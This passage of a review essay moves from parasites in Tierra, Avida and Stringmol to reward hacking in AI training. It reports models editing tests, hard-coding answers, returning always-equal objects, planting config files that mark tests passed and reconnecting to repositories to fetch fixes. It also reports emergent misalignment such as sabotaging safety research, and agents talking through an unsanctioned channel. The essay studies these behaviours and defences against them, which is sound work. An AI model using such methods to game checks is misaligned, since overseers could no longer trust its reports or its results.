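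The 2014 experiments avoid both problems. Zaman and colleagues traced each population's family tree to find when its most recent common ancestor had lived. In a typical population with parasites, this ancestor appeared 3 percent of the way through the run, so lineages that had split near the beginning were still alive at the end. Without parasites, it typically appeared 70 percent of the way through, because the descendants of one later host had replaced all the others. The difference remained when the parasite group included runs in which the parasites had died out.

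### The effect of parasites on complexity

The 2014 experiments mainly tested whether parasites make hosts more complex. Avida's language has only one logic instruction, NAND, which gives a 0 where both numbers have a 1 and a 1 everywhere else. Organisms have to build every other function from it, so a function's complexity can be measured by the minimum number of NANDs it needs. NOT and NAND need one, AND needs two, OR needs three, XOR needs four and EQU needs five.

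In the earlier EQU experiment that Zimmer described, the researchers gave larger rewards for harder functions. The 2014 experiments rewarded every function equally, so a host that performed EQU got no more of the resource than one that performed NOT. It might also reproduce more slowly because it had more code to execute.

EQU evolved in 17 of the 50 populations with parasites and in none of the 50 without. Average complexity also rose much faster with parasites and reached a much higher level.

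Complexity rose slightly even without parasites. The first hosts performed only NOT, and a host that performed nothing could not reproduce, so complexity could not fall. Mutations that made hosts more complex could survive even if they brought no advantage, and some of them survived.

In a third set of runs, the group removed all parasites halfway through, after 250,000 updates. At the end, the hosts in these runs were much less complex than hosts that had kept their parasites, but more complex than hosts that had never had any. Hosts therefore needed parasites to maintain the highest complexity.

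Parasites died out by themselves in 12 of the 50 runs. In 11 of these, they died out after 22,000 updates and after the hosts had evolved XOR or EQU. Perhaps the hosts had found a function that no parasite could perform in time. The group kept these 12 runs in the main comparison, which if anything should have reduced the measured effect of parasites.

### Why hosts did not return to simple functions

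The need to escape parasites doesn't by itself explain the rise in complexity. The first new function to evolve was nearly always NAND, which is no more complex than NOT. Hosts could have switched to NAND and then back to NOT once the parasites followed.

An arms race in which each side needs ever more complex functions doesn't explain it either. A host that performs EQU is protected only from parasites that cannot perform EQU, not from simpler parasites in general. The same rule applies to every function, however complex.

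Zaman and colleagues concluded that the parasites had a kind of memory. Individual parasites often performed four or five functions, including ones that hosts had stopped using, while most hosts performed only one. A host that went back to the NOT function would meet parasites that could still perform it. As the parasites accumulated the simple functions, hosts could escape only by evolving harder functions.

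Runs that began with complex hosts support this. When the first hosts and parasites performed only EQU, hosts quickly escaped to simpler functions, and their average complexity fell before levelling off at about the same value as in the runs that had started with NOT. Parasites therefore pushed hosts towards whatever functions were unused, which in this case were simple ones.

The group also tried to remove the parasites' memory. They generated mutants of a single host until one resisted the current parasite, then generated mutants of the parasite until one could infect that host, and repeated this for 50 rounds. Because they kept only one parasite at each step, it gained little advantage from retaining old functions. Of 100 such experiments, 56 completed all the rounds, and their hosts ended no more complex than hosts that had evolved without parasites. This fits the explanation, but the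 procedure also removed competition among hosts and among parasites, so the loss of memory may not be the only cause.

Two further treatments let hosts evolve while preventing parasites from responding to them. In the first, every newborn parasite received a random genotype from a list that the group had saved halfway through an earlier run. In the second, the group changed the list every 1,000 updates to replay the whole history of the earlier parasites. In both treatments, hosts became more complex than hosts without parasites, but less complex than hosts whose parasites could respond.

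The result for the fixed list is stronger than the result for the replay, because many hosts in the replay spent part of the experiment without parasites. Hosts drove the parasites extinct in 30 replay runs, including the 12 in which the original parasites had already died out, but in only three of 49 runs with the fixed list.

The result also depends on the infection rule. If parasites had to match their hosts exactly, a parasite with five functions could not infect a host with one. An individual parasite that kept its old functions would lose its current hosts, and hosts might simply have alternated between NOT and NAND.

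Virulence may matter too, but the 2014 experiments used only one value. Seoane and Solé (2019), in *How Turing parasites expand the computational landscape of digital life*, varied a similar quantity in a simpler model. Their hosts earn rewards by predicting a string of bits, and their parasites take some of that reward by predicting the host. A host can protect itself by guessing some bits at random, but it then predicts its environment less accurately.

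In one test, parasites that gained 0.4 per correct prediction died out whether or not hosts behaved randomly, so randomness did not help the hosts. At 0.5, a moderate amount of randomness eliminated the parasites and left the host better off. At 0.7, the parasites survived even in completely unpredictable hosts, so randomness only left the host worse off. If Avida behaves similarly, parasites with very low or very high virulence might increase host complexity less than those with a virulence of 0.8.

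### How hosts evolved to change functions more easily

Having two functions is risky for an Avida host because it can catch parasites associated with either one. A host lineage passes through this stage if it gains a new function before losing the old one. A single mutation that replaces one function with another avoids it.

Zaman and colleagues measured how often such mutations were possible by testing every change to a single instruction in the most common host at the end of each run. Mutations that switched functions were more than ten times as common in hosts that had evolved with parasites. These hosts usually performed more complex functions, which might have explained the difference, so the group also compared pairs of hosts that performed the same functions. Switching mutations were still more common in the hosts from runs with parasites.

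When parasites target a function, host lineages that can quickly switch functions are more likely to survive. They pass on the code that makes switching easy, even though a host gains nothing itself from how easily its descendants can change. The group compares this code to certain stretches of DNA that mutate unusually often in disease-causing bacteria.

This was an unplanned response to the designers' rules. The infection rule made it harmful for hosts to perform several functions, and the resource rule made it fatal to perform none. Hosts evolved genomes that could move from one function to another without performing several or none along the way. This defence gave them no access to another organism's code or processor time.

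### Parasites as a fixed role

In Tierra, one flipped bit can turn a host's offspring into a parasite, whereas in these Avida experiments the researchers introduced the parasites themselves. Strona, Bradshaw and colleagues (2023) state in *Time-travelling pathogens and their risk to ecological communities* that free-living organisms in Avida cannot evolve into parasites, and parasites cannot become free-living.

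Hosts in Tierra can produce new parasites after the old ones die out, but in Avida parasites stay extinct unless the experimenter adds more. The 2014 group's average for parasites covered 50 runs at the start but only 38 by the end, because parasites had died out in the other 12.

The rules also exclude most of what followed parasites in Tierra. A hyper-parasite needs a parasite's instruction pointer to enter the hyper-parasite's code, but an Avida parasite brings its own code and doesn't need to call its host's. A second parasite cannot enter an infected host to compete for processor time, and a host cannot create threads to regain its share.

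None of these Avida studies reports a new way of taking processor time. This is only weak evidence that none evolved, because the researchers were measuring functions, diversity and population sizes. But another route seems unlikely, since parasites could enter a host only by injection, and the system decided whether each injection succeeded.

Avida's designers chose fixed roles for parasites, but other Avida experiments do without them. Fortuna and colleagues describe experiments in which predators evolve from prey. The designers supplied an attack instruction, and mutation and selection determined which organisms used it. An organism that acquires the instruction by mutation can kill a neighbour and gain resources in proportion to what the victim had collected. Prey then evolve behaviour that helps them avoid attack.

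### Reintroducing parasites from the past

Strona and colleagues used Avida's fixed roles to study what might happen if melting ice released ancient microbes. They created 100 worlds with different resources and 2,500 to 15,000 locations each, and ran 11 populations in each world. They saved one parasite genotype from every run at a random time between updates 50,000 and 150,000.

They then repeated each run exactly up to a random time between updates 150,000 and 200,000, at which point they put the old parasite into 5 percent of the locations. The original run, without the invasion, served as the control. Parasites had died out before the planned invasion in about a third of the 1,100 runs, so they analysed the remaining 748.

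Only 3.1 percent of the invading lineages lasted at least 50,000 updates, which the group calls exceptionally successful, compared with 5.4 percent of the parasite lineages already present. Invaders that could perform more functions tended to last longer, with a rank correlation of 0.56. This agrees with the 2014 finding that parasites benefit from keeping old functions. Invaders from further back in time tended to do worse, so the results gave no general sign that losing old resistance had made hosts easy targets.

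Most invasions barely changed the number of host genotypes. Over the first 2,500 updates, invaded populations had on average 0.3 percent fewer host genotypes than the control. The change was substantial in 1.1 percent of cases, with extremes of a 32 percent loss and a 12 percent gain.

To see how much of this was chance, the group compared pairs of control runs that diverged at random without an invasion, and the largest loss was 11.4 percent. When they added more of a parasite that was already present, the largest loss was 13.7 percent. Old parasites therefore seem able to cause unusually large losses. But these comparisons rest on the most extreme results among hundreds of runs, which can vary widely when an experiment is repeated.

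### Stringmol, where any molecule can become a parasite

Stringmol is an artificial chemistry in which parasites arise by mutation, as they do in Tierra. *What is a Parasite?* (Stepney and Hickinbotham, 2021) describes its molecules as short programs that react in pairs. Two molecules bind if parts of their code match well enough, and then one usually runs its program and copies the other. Copying sometimes introduces errors. Each molecule has a fixed chance of decaying in every time step, so a type that nothing copies soon disappears.

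If molecule A copies molecule B, but B never copies A, then B is a parasite on A. But B might copy another molecule, C, so Stepney and Hickinbotham had to classify the molecules' reactions instead of classifying each molecule as a parasite or a replicator. This analysis is unnecessary in Avida, because the experimenter decides at the start which organisms are parasites.

In early versions of Stringmol, any molecule could meet any other. Populations like this tend to evolve parasites, copy themselves faster and faster, and then die out. A simplified model shows why. Let *R* and *P* be the numbers of replicators and parasites, *f* the fraction of space that is free and *d* the decay rate. If replicators copy one another at rate *k* and copy parasites at rate *k′*, then

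d*R*/d*t* = *R*(*kRf* − *d*) and d*P*/d*t* = *P*(*k′Rf* − *d*).

If parasites take less time to copy than replicators, *k′* is larger than *k*, and the ratio of parasites to replicators keeps rising as long as there are replicators and free space. The parasites fill the space, *f* falls, and replicators decay faster than they can copy one another. Once the replicators are gone, nothing copies the parasites either.

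Later versions place the molecules on a grid whose opposite edges join. A molecule can react only with molecules in the eight locations around it, and a new copy must go into a free location next to the molecule that started the reaction. If there is none, the copy is lost. Hickinbotham's group found that the molecules formed spatial patterns that prevented extinction, though some runs still seem to have died out early. In the runs that survived, the molecules evolved to copy more slowly and their populations became larger.

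The grid probably helps because parasites tend to use up the replicators around them. A patch full of parasites then decays, and replicators from elsewhere can move into the empty space. This limits the damage without making parasitism impossible or giving molecules fixed roles.

In the 2011 and 2014 Avida experiments, parasites and offspring went to random locations, so hosts had no such spatial protection, but parasites and hosts still coexisted in most runs. Unlike a Stringmol replicator, which copies whatever it binds to, an Avida host copies only itself. Avida's hosts could also become resistant by changing which functions they performed, and at a virulence of 0.8 an infected host still had some processor time.

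*Tapes Together Strong* leaves roles more open than Stringmol does. Its world begins with random bytes on a shared circular tape, so even the ability to copy has to evolve. Acting, stealing and overwriting all draw on the same local store of energy, so stealing benefits an agent only if it brings in more energy than it uses. In Avida, by contrast, the experimenter sets the parasite's share in advance.

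## Closing exploits in reinforcement-learning environments

Unlike Ray, a designer who trains an agent by reinforcement learning gives it a task, and usually wants to stop it from getting the reward without doing that task.

### Hide-and-seek: a historical case

In *Emergent Tool Use From Multi-Agent Autocurricula*, Baker, Kanitscheider and colleagues (2019) trained two teams of simulated agents at OpenAI to play hide-and-seek among walls, boxes and ramps. The agents were small neural networks with 1.6 million parameters, and most research on exploits has since moved to language models. The work is still a useful comparison with Tierra and Avida because the researchers made rules against some exploits and left others alone.

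At each step of the game, hiders gained a point if all were out of sight and lost one if a seeker saw any of them. Seekers received the opposite score. Agents could move objects and lock them in place, but no rule rewarded them for doing so. After about 25 million games, hiders began to build shelters from boxes. Seekers then learned to climb in using ramps, and hiders learned to drag the ramps to the edge of the play area and lock them there.

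The researchers thought this would be the last stage. After 380 million games, however, seekers began to climb a locked ramp, step onto a box and ride it to the shelter. This "box surfing" worked because an agent could push itself along even when off the ground, and a box it was holding moved with it. The researchers left the flaw in the simulation, and hiders eventually learned to lock the boxes before building a shelter, after 458 million games according to Quanta Magazine's *Playing Hide-and-Seek, Machines Invent New Tools*. Like Tierra's resistant hosts, the hiders countered an exploit without any change to the rules, though teams of one or two hiders often ran out of time to lock every box.

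Without a penalty for leaving the play area, hiders occasionally learned to take a box and run with it endlessly, according to Packt Hub's summary of OpenAI's findings. The researchers therefore deducted 10 points from agents that went too far outside an 18-metre square. With this penalty, hiders in the main game went on to build shelters. In simplified games with one hider and no walls, the hider still ran away and used boxes as movable shields, so the penalty may have limited where hiders ran without ending the tactic.

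Agents also exploited errors in the simulated physics. Hiders pushed ramps out of the play area, and seekers launched themselves into the air by running at a wall with a ramp at the right angle. Baker and colleagues mention no rule against either exploit in the main game. In a simpler version, agents lost reward for taking objects outside, which would have discouraged removing ramps.

A variant of the game gives better evidence about penalties, because the team tried it with three versions of the same rule. Hiders had to protect food in the middle of the area, and the researchers hoped they would build a large fort around it. Instead, hiders used the preparation period, when seekers could not move, to push the seekers into a corner and wall them in. They did this even though they lost a point for being near the outer walls after that period.

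Without that penalty, the tactic appeared after 35 billion steps instead of 70 billion. When the penalty applied throughout the game, the tactic still appeared, but only after 140 billion steps, and hiders carried it out differently, staying in the middle and using long boxes to push the seekers away. The penalty was meant to keep hiders near the food, so the experiment tested a rule that made the tactic less rewarding, not a rule against trapping seekers.

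### How a coding model can pass its tests

Coding is now the main setting for this problem. In a typical task, a language model receives a software project, a description of a bug, and tools for editing files and running commands. When the model finishes, another program runs a set of tests and gives a reward of 1 if they all pass and 0 if any fails. Training reinforces a rewarded attempt whether or not it fixed the bug.

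Suppose the task is to write a function that recognises prime numbers, and the tests use 7, 9 and 11. A legitimate solution checks each number for divisors. A model could also edit the tests to accept wrong answers, or write a function that returns stored answers for those three numbers. Researchers call the second method special-casing. It requires only read access to the tests, and it earns the same reward as a legitimate solution.

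A model can also interfere with the program that reports the results. *Do Androids Dream of Breaking the Game?* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2026) demonstrated this on SWE-bench, a widely used collection of real bug reports. Before scoring, SWE-bench restores its listed test files to their original state but leaves any new files in place, which is like write-protecting only some of a host's memory addresses in Tierra. The team added a nine-line configuration file that the testing program loads automatically and that marks every test as passed.

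### Tasks that a model can pass only by cheating

A passing score on an ordinary task does not reveal how the model earned it. Zhong, Raghunathan and Carlini (2025), in *ImpossibleBench*, removed this ambiguity by making the tests contradict the task description. They used 349 tasks from SWE-bench and 103 from LiveCodeBench, a collection of shorter programming problems, and made two impossible versions of each:

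- In the "one-off" version, they changed the expected answer in a single test.
- In the "conflicting" version, they kept the original test and added a copy that expects a different answer, so the tests also contradict each other.

The researchers instructed models to follow the description, leave the tests alone, and stop and explain if a test was wrong. A model that obeyed would score zero, so they counted every pass as cheating.

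A language model wrote the altered tests and could have introduced errors. For SWE-bench, the researchers ran the tests on both the known correct solution and the unrepaired code, and discarded any test that either one passed. They could not do this for LiveCodeBench, which has no standard solutions.

GPT-5 cheated on 76 percent of the one-off SWE-bench tasks and 54 percent of the conflicting ones, but on only 2.9 percent of the one-off LiveCodeBench problems. Claude Opus 4.1 cheated on 50 percent of the conflicting SWE-bench tasks, and o3 on 49 percent. All these models are from 2025. More capable models generally cheated more, although newer Claude models cheated less than an older one. These rates don't predict how often a model cheats on ordinary tasks, which it can also pass honestly.

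Besides editing tests and special-casing, models used two subtler methods. Some made their function return an object that evaluates as equal to anything the test compares it with. Others made the function count its calls and return a different answer the second time, which satisfies two contradictory tests in turn.

The models cheated in different ways. On the conflicting SWE-bench tasks, Claude models and Qwen3-Coder edited the tests in more than 79 percent of their successful cheats, while GPT-5 and o3 used each of the four cheating methods in more than 14 percent of theirs. A rule against editing tests should therefore affect the Claude models more than GPT-5 and o3.

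### Open, read-only and hidden tests

Zhong, Raghunathan and Carlini compared three levels of access to the tests in SWE-bench tasks. In their standard setting, a model could read and change them. In the read-only setting, the system undid any changes before scoring. In the third setting, the model could not see the tests.

| Access to tests | Cheating on impossible tasks | Performance on the original tasks | Closest rule in Tierra or Avida |
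|---|---|---|---|
| Open | All four methods work | High | No protection, as in Core War |
| Read-only | Editing tests fails, but the other methods still work | About as high as with open tests | Tierra's write protection |
| Hidden | Near zero | Lower | Avida's private memory |

Read-only tests have the same weakness as Tierra's write protection. A model can still special-case a test it can't edit, just as a parasite could use host code it couldn't change. The read-only setting worked especially well on Claude Opus 4.1, as expected, because that model mostly cheated by editing tests.

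The researchers do not report how often models used each remaining method in the read-only setting. Some models that could no longer edit tests may have switched to special-casing, which would be displacement, or may have failed.

Hiding the tests removes access altogether, as private memory does in Avida, but it can also make the original task harder. An Avida organism carries all the code it needs, so it loses nothing when its neighbours' memory is closed. A coding model, however, can learn from the tests what the description leaves out, such as the exact wording of an error message. Models solved fewer of the original tasks when the tests were hidden, and read-only access restored their performance.

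Hiding the tests also did not quite eliminate cheating. The researchers attribute most of the remaining passes to solutions that models had made flexible enough to satisfy unexpected tests. Hidden tests still run the model's code, and Ofria's Avida organisms got past a test they could not read by behaving differently while being tested.

The researchers also reduced cheating without closing any exploit. They let models end a task by flagging it for a human, so a model that could not pass honestly no longer had to keep submitting solutions. On the conflicting SWE-bench tasks, this option lowered GPT-5's cheating rate from 54 to 9 percent and o3's from 49 to 12 percent, but it had much less effect on Claude Opus 4.1.

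### Exploit rates before and after hardening

Simple restrictions can remove most exploitation without making honest work harder. In *Reward Hacking Benchmark*, Thaman (2026) gave 13 models multi-step tasks such as searching logs and training small prediction models. The ordinary version followed common practice and left the grading scripts and related files where models could find them. The hardened version combined four measures, which Thaman also tested separately.

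| Environment | Runs with an exploit |
|---|---|
| Ordinary | 6.5% |
| Fewer files within the model's reach | 4.1% |
| Random file names or markers in intermediate results | 5.2% |
| Separate verification of each step | 4.4% |
| Grader outside the model's environment, with strict format checks | 3.8% |
| All four measures | 0.8% |

Models completed 83.2 percent of tasks in the ordinary version and 82.8 percent in the hardened one, a difference that could easily be due to chance. In one task in the ordinary version, o3 found a file that listed the answers and copied them, which took two steps instead of about eight. When o3 couldn't reach that file, it solved the task as intended.

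The results show no sign that models often switched to another exploit when a measure blocked one. If they had, each measure alone would have achieved little, and the combination would have achieved more than the sum of the separate reductions. The separate reductions add up to 8.5 percentage points, while the combined reduction was 5.7, so the measures evidently blocked some of the same exploits.

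Thaman detected exploits with fixed rules based on known types, so new kinds could have been missed. A manual check of 50 runs in which the rules had detected no exploits also found none, but that is a small sample when exploits are rare. The models also did not train in the hardened environment, so they could not learn ways around it. Thaman expects hardening to bring diminishing returns as models find subtler exploits.

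Task difficulty also affects how often models cheat. When Thaman made the honest work harder and left the available exploits unchanged, the exploit rate rose for all 13 models, from 11.8 to 19.6 percent for o3 and from zero to 1.8 percent for Claude Sonnet 4.5. *ImpossibleBench* found the opposite pattern, with more cheating on the impossible versions of easier tasks. The two results may be compatible. Thaman's models could choose between honest work and a shortcut, so harder work made the shortcut more attractive. The models in *ImpossibleBench* could not pass the impossible tasks through honest work, and the easier ones may have left them more time to find a way to cheat.

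### A fix that held against recorded attacks

The clearest documented success is the hardening of KernelBench, a test of how well models write fast code for graphics processors. Zhong, Segal and colleagues repaired its verifier with their automated attacker and fixer, both run by Gemini 3 Flash, then tried attacks by stronger models. Against the original verifier, attacks based on published exploits succeeded 62 percent of the time. Without such hints, Gemini 3.1 Pro succeeded 76 percent of the time and Claude Opus 4.7 61 percent. All three rates fell to zero by the eighth round of repairs and stayed there until the end.

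The final verifier also rejected every honest solution the team tried, because the fixer had blocked the standard method for loading custom code. During the repairs, the team had checked only that a reference solution still passed, and that solution did not use this method. After the team had the fixer relax two of the defences, the verifier accepted 98 percent of Gemini's honest attempts and 92 percent of Claude's, about as many as before the repairs, and still rejected all the attacks.

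However, the team recorded the attacks once and scored the same submissions against every version of the verifier. The zero therefore shows that those attacks had stopped working, but it does not show whether the stronger models would have failed if they had adapted to the repairs. The automated attacker, which could read the verifier's code, was still finding new exploits when the run ended.

On Terminal Bench, a collection of command-line tasks, the same method only partly worked. Gemini 3.1 Pro's success rate at exploiting the tasks fell from 39 to 17 percent without hints and from 50 to 39 percent with published exploits. The pass rate for honest attempts also fell, from 76 to 65 percent. One task, which requires securely erasing a file, could not be fixed by changing the verifier because secure erasure and ordinary deletion leave identical results in the test environment.

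### Attacking again after a patch

Wang and colleagues tested displacement more directly by attacking each benchmark again after patching it. Before the patches, their automated attacker, which could read a benchmark's code, earned nearly perfect scores on nine of ten benchmarks without solving any tasks. One round of patches reduced the success of almost every original exploit to near zero. But when the attacker looked for new exploits, it succeeded again on most benchmarks, and only four of the patches cut the share of exploitable tasks by more than half.

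The patch probably caused the change of method, because the attacker had no reason to look for another exploit while the first worked on nearly every task. Many of the alternatives must have existed already, since the first audit had found 219 separate flaws. The patches shifted attacks to these existing flaws more than they created new ones.

The team continued with the four benchmarks where patching had worked well. After three rounds, fewer than 10 percent of their tasks were exploitable, and two of them, WebArena and OSWorld, had no exploitable tasks. These two results are the best evidence here that repeated patching can end exploitation by an attacker that adapts after each patch, though a more capable attacker might still find an exploit.

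Wang and colleagues attribute the difference to how the benchmarks were built. Those that stayed secure mostly kept the agent apart from the scoring program and accepted its results only in a fixed format. In some of the others, the agent and the scoring program ran in the same process, so the agent could tamper with the patched scoring program too. The team describes such flaws as "not bugs to be patched, but design choices to be undone". Avida similarly separates organisms by giving each its own private memory.

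### New exploits during training

Tests on finished models cannot show what a model would learn by training in the repaired environment. Developers' reports come closer to showing this, but they rarely include rates.

Many training tasks use an old version of a public software project, and the real fix exists in a later version. A model with access to the project's full history can look up the answer. The *Qwen3-Coder-Next Technical Report* (2026) says that after the developers had dealt with this known leak, the model found many new ways to get the answer in later stages of training, such as reconnecting its local copy to the project's website or downloading the history again.

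By the standards of a developer's report, this is strong evidence of displacement. A model has no reason to reconnect a project to its source unless something has cut the connection, so the new exploit makes sense only as a way around the repair. The developers could not turn off internet access, because models also need it to install software and read documentation. Instead, they blocked any command that combined a code repository link with a network access tool, and told the model why. After inspecting a sample of the model's work by hand, they reported that they had effectively eliminated the exploits. They give no exploit rate from before or after the change, and a filter of this kind blocks only the commands its designers thought of.

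Blocking an exploit from the start may prevent the model from learning it. *SWE-Master* (2026) describes a model whose environment blocked attempts to look up solutions throughout training. When its developers later lifted the restriction, the model did slightly worse on its coding tasks. They suggest that it had never become skilled at finding solutions online, so trying to do so worked less well than solving the problems itself. This is a small difference in one model, but nothing suggests that the restriction had merely suppressed an exploit the model had already learned well.

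Other developers search for leaks before training begins. *MiMo-V2.6* (2026) describes a "hack agent" that attacked the training environments. The developers closed the leaks it found and repeated this until it could find no successful exploit in any of them. How much this proves depends on the hack agent. In one version of the KernelBench experiment, an attacker that could not read the verifier stopped finding exploits after two rounds, yet 52 percent of the attacks based on published exploits still worked.

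The answer to a task can also leak from several places. *Maco-RL* (2026) reports that models copied solutions from a project's history, from files left over from building the software, and from a second copy of the source code. The developers removed all three and restored protected test files before scoring, but they do not report how often models cheated afterwards.

### Why repairing the reward has limits

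Most of these repairs change what an agent can reach, but a designer can change the reward instead. *Large Language Models Hack Rewards, and Society* (2026) describes training a model in simulated settings, such as pharmaceutical patents and credit cards, where new constraints closed loopholes as the model found them. Loopholes still kept accumulating over 100 rounds. Many patches restricted visible terms in the reward and not the mechanism behind the exploit, so later outputs often used the same underlying exploit in a form that complied with the patch's wording.

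A theorem explains why no such patch can be complete. Skalse, Howe and Krasheninnikov (2022), in *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking*, compare the true reward, which measures what the designer wants, with a proxy, which is the reward the agent actually receives. Let *J*<sub>true</sub>(π) and *J*<sub>proxy</sub>(π) be the average total of each that a policy π earns. The pair is hackable if there are two policies, π and π′, for which

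*J*<sub>proxy</sub>(π) > *J*<sub>proxy</sub>(π′) and *J*<sub>true</sub>(π) < *J*<sub>true</sub>(π′).

Switching from π′ to π improves the score but makes the real result worse. If no two policies meet this condition, the pair of reward functions is unhackable.

The theorem concerns stochastic policies, which choose each action with some probability. If an agent can follow any such policy, two rewards are unhackable only if one of them gives every policy the same total or, trivially, if both rank all policies identically, as a reward and its double do.

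This condition is very strict, as a simple example shows. Suppose that an agent can leave a bug alone, repair part of it or repair all of it:

| Action | Proxy reward | True reward |
|---|---|---|
| No repair | 0 | 0 |
| Partial repair | 1 | 2 |
| Full repair | 3 | 3 |

Both rewards rank the three actions in the same order, so switching from always taking one action to always taking another cannot raise one reward and lower the other. But if an agent that always makes a partial repair starts tossing a coin to choose between a full repair and none, its average proxy reward rises from 1 to 1.5 while its average true reward falls from 2 to 1.5. The pair is therefore hackable, even though the agent has not cheated in any ordinary sense.

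The general argument relies on the same kind of mixing. A policy's total reward is a sum over states *s* and actions *a*,

*J*(π) = Σ *d*<sub>π</sub>(*s*, *a*) *R*(*s*, *a*),

where *R* is the reward for an action and *d*<sub>π</sub> is how often the policy takes it, with later actions usually counting for less. By adjusting its probabilities, an agent can shift these frequencies slightly in any direction the environment allows. Unless one reward is constant or the two rank every policy identically, some shift raises the proxy and lowers the true reward.

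A designer who patches only the reward replaces one imperfect proxy with another, and the theorem applies to the new one as well. The theorem does not establish how much harm the remaining discrepancies could do, or whether an agent would ever find them during training. In the example, an agent that keeps improving its proxy reward ends up making full repairs, as the designer wants.

The theorem also doesn't show that restricting access must fail, because hackability depends on the environment and on which policies are available. Skalse and colleagues prove that non-trivial unhackable pairs always exist if the agent is limited to a finite set of policies. *Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking* (2025) gives an example in which a repaired reward is unhackable relative to a set of two policies.

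Making tests read-only changes the environment so that editing them no longer earns reward. The theorem still applies to whatever the agent can do in the new environment, and some pair of policies will usually remain hackable there. But a restriction can achieve the designer's aim of stopping a particular exploit without making the reward perfect. If it removes every situation in which the proxy and the true reward disagree, it can even make those two rewards unhackable.

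Even with restrictions, something has to pass between the agent and the grader, and the agent can exploit it. *Scalable Weak-to-Strong Verifier Hardening for Agent Environments* (2026) explains that once grading runs in a separate environment, an attack has to work through the agent's submitted outputs or the way the grader checks them. This leaves far fewer openings than a shared process does, but special-casing is still possible.

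The separation also has to work in practice. The research organisations METR and Redwood Research found that about 1,200 OpenAI agents in supposedly isolated environments had communicated through an unsanctioned channel in July 2026 (Greenblatt 2026, *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*).

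## Allowing exploits during training

A developer can also leave an exploit open and change what a model learns from using it. The argument for this relies on evidence that cheating in training can affect how a language model behaves in other situations.

### What a model learned from cheating on tests

In *Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Production RL* (2025), MacDiarmid, Wright and colleagues at Anthropic and Redwood Research trained a model by reinforcement learning on coding tasks where some exploits worked. The model knew about these exploits either from descriptions in the prompt or from earlier training on invented documents about them.

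Working at the UK government's AI Security Institute, Golechha, Black and Bloom rebuilt the experiment with the same three exploits in *(Some) Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Non-Production RL* (2026). A model could exit before the tests ran, return an object that counted as equal to anything, or add a configuration file that changed the test results.

The Anthropic model learned to cheat and also began to misbehave in unrelated tests. According to the summary in *Shallow Beliefs* (Jose and Stastny, 2026), it reasoned about harmful goals, cooperated with malicious actors and sabotaged safety research. Researchers call this spread from a narrow bad behaviour to broad misbehaviour "emergent misalignment".

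Ordinary safety training hid the problem without removing it. Dubiński, Betley and colleagues (2026) report in *Conditional misalignment* that this training reduced misbehaviour to zero in chat-like tests, but that up to 70 percent of it remained in some tests where the model acted as an agent.

MacDiarmid's group suggested that the model had learned from its original training text to associate cheating with other bad behaviour, so rewarding cheating strengthened the rest. If this is right, the damage should depend on what the cheating means in context. Consistent with this, *How hard is it to inoculate against misalignment* (Jose, 2026) reports that the group's model learned the exploits later but became more misaligned when the prompt told it not to use them. Under that prompt, the model disobeyed an instruction every time it earned reward through an exploit.

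### How inoculation prompting works

Inoculation prompting does the reverse, and gives permission:

1. The developer adds a line to the training prompt that makes the exploit acceptable. One version in Jose and Stastny's experiments reads, "Reward hacking is considered aligned behavior in this case."
2. The model attempts the task with this line in view, uses an exploit and passes the tests.
3. Training strengthens what the model did, as a response to a prompt that allowed it.
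4. The developer leaves the line out when testing or deploying the model.

The exploit earns as much reward as before, but using it no longer goes against instructions. In the 2025 study, the model kept cheating during training, but its wider misbehaviour fell by 75 to 90 percent.

The permission had to be present when the model acted. MacDiarmid's group also added the permission to recorded attempts afterwards and trained a model to imitate them. Dubiński and colleagues report that this model still became misaligned, especially in tests where it acted as an agent.

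### Two earlier papers with demonstrations

A month before that study, two teams had published the technique under the same name. They used supervised training, in which a model learns to imitate example answers.

Wichers, Ebtekar and colleagues (2025), in *Inoculation Prompting*, trained a small model on solutions that passed one visible test by hard-coding the expected answer. When the training prompts asked for code that worked only on that test, the model later cheated less and solved more problems correctly than a model trained without that request. Unrelated instructions, such as avoiding the language C#, worked much less well.

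Tan, Woodruff and colleagues (2025), in their own *Inoculation Prompting*, trained a model on answers to maths questions. The answers were in Spanish and in capital letters, and the training included the line "You always speak in Spanish." Without the line, the trained model answered in English but still often used capitals.

Tan later trained a model on examples of insecure code, which usually cause emergent misalignment. Including the line "You are a malicious, evil assistant" during training almost eliminated the broad misbehaviour, but the model still wrote insecure code. Inoculation therefore seems to suppress the behaviour that the prompt describes, which in Tan's case was malice rather than insecure coding. This fits Wichers's result, where prompts that described the cheating reduced it.

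Tan and colleagues suggest that the prompt makes the behaviour less surprising, so training puts less pressure on the model to change as a whole. In a simplified case, a model chooses among a few complete answers and gives the demonstrated one a probability *p*. The usual training loss is −ln *p*, and the push on that answer's score is proportional to 1 − *p*. If permission raises a cheating answer's probability from 1 percent to 90 percent, the push falls from 0.99 to 0.1.

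Wichers and colleagues found some support for this. In four of the five cases they examined, prompts that drew out more of the behaviour before training also tended to suppress it better afterwards, with correlations from 0.57 to 0.90. The fifth case fits the explanation poorly, because none of the prompts made the untrained Qwen 2 model cheat, yet they still worked as inoculation. The calculation also fits reinforcement learning less well, because a model that is permitted to cheat during training does so more often and collects more reward for it.

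### Inoculation compared with a patched environment

Jose and Stastny compared inoculation with patching the exploits. They trained Llama-3.3-70B on 103 coding problems with incorrect tests, which it could pass by exiting early or storing the expected answers. They also made a version of the environment with these exploits patched.

In the open environment, the models cheated on nearly every problem. Those trained without permission to cheat became clearly more misaligned. In one test, the model works as a trading assistant and can frame a human colleague for a legal violation to gain influence. Models trained with permission scored about the same as models that had never learned to cheat, so on these measures inoculation prevented the wider misalignment about as well as a patch would have.

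Golechha and colleagues found no such benefit. They trained Olmo-7B, a small open model, with six different prompts, and it learned to cheat under all of them. Misbehaviour in two of the main tests was highest with inoculation prompts. But they did only one run per prompt, and cheating produced little misalignment in their experiments. In the version with exploits in the prompt, their most misaligned models misbehaved between 4 and 6.4 percent of the time on average. At rates this low, a single run could easily miss a benefit or show a false harm.

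Jose and Stastny also tried to give the permission in advance. They trained models on about 56,000 invented documents that presented reward hacking as useful to developers for finding and fixing flaws. The models came to describe it favourably and held to that view in debate. After learning to cheat, however, they were more misaligned than models that had not read the documents, with combined scores of 0.37 to 0.55 against 0.25 to 0.36. A model's stated approval of cheating is therefore a poor predictor of how cheating will affect it. Adding permission to the training prompt still helped these models, though one of the prompts worked unreliably.

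### The model still fails the intended task

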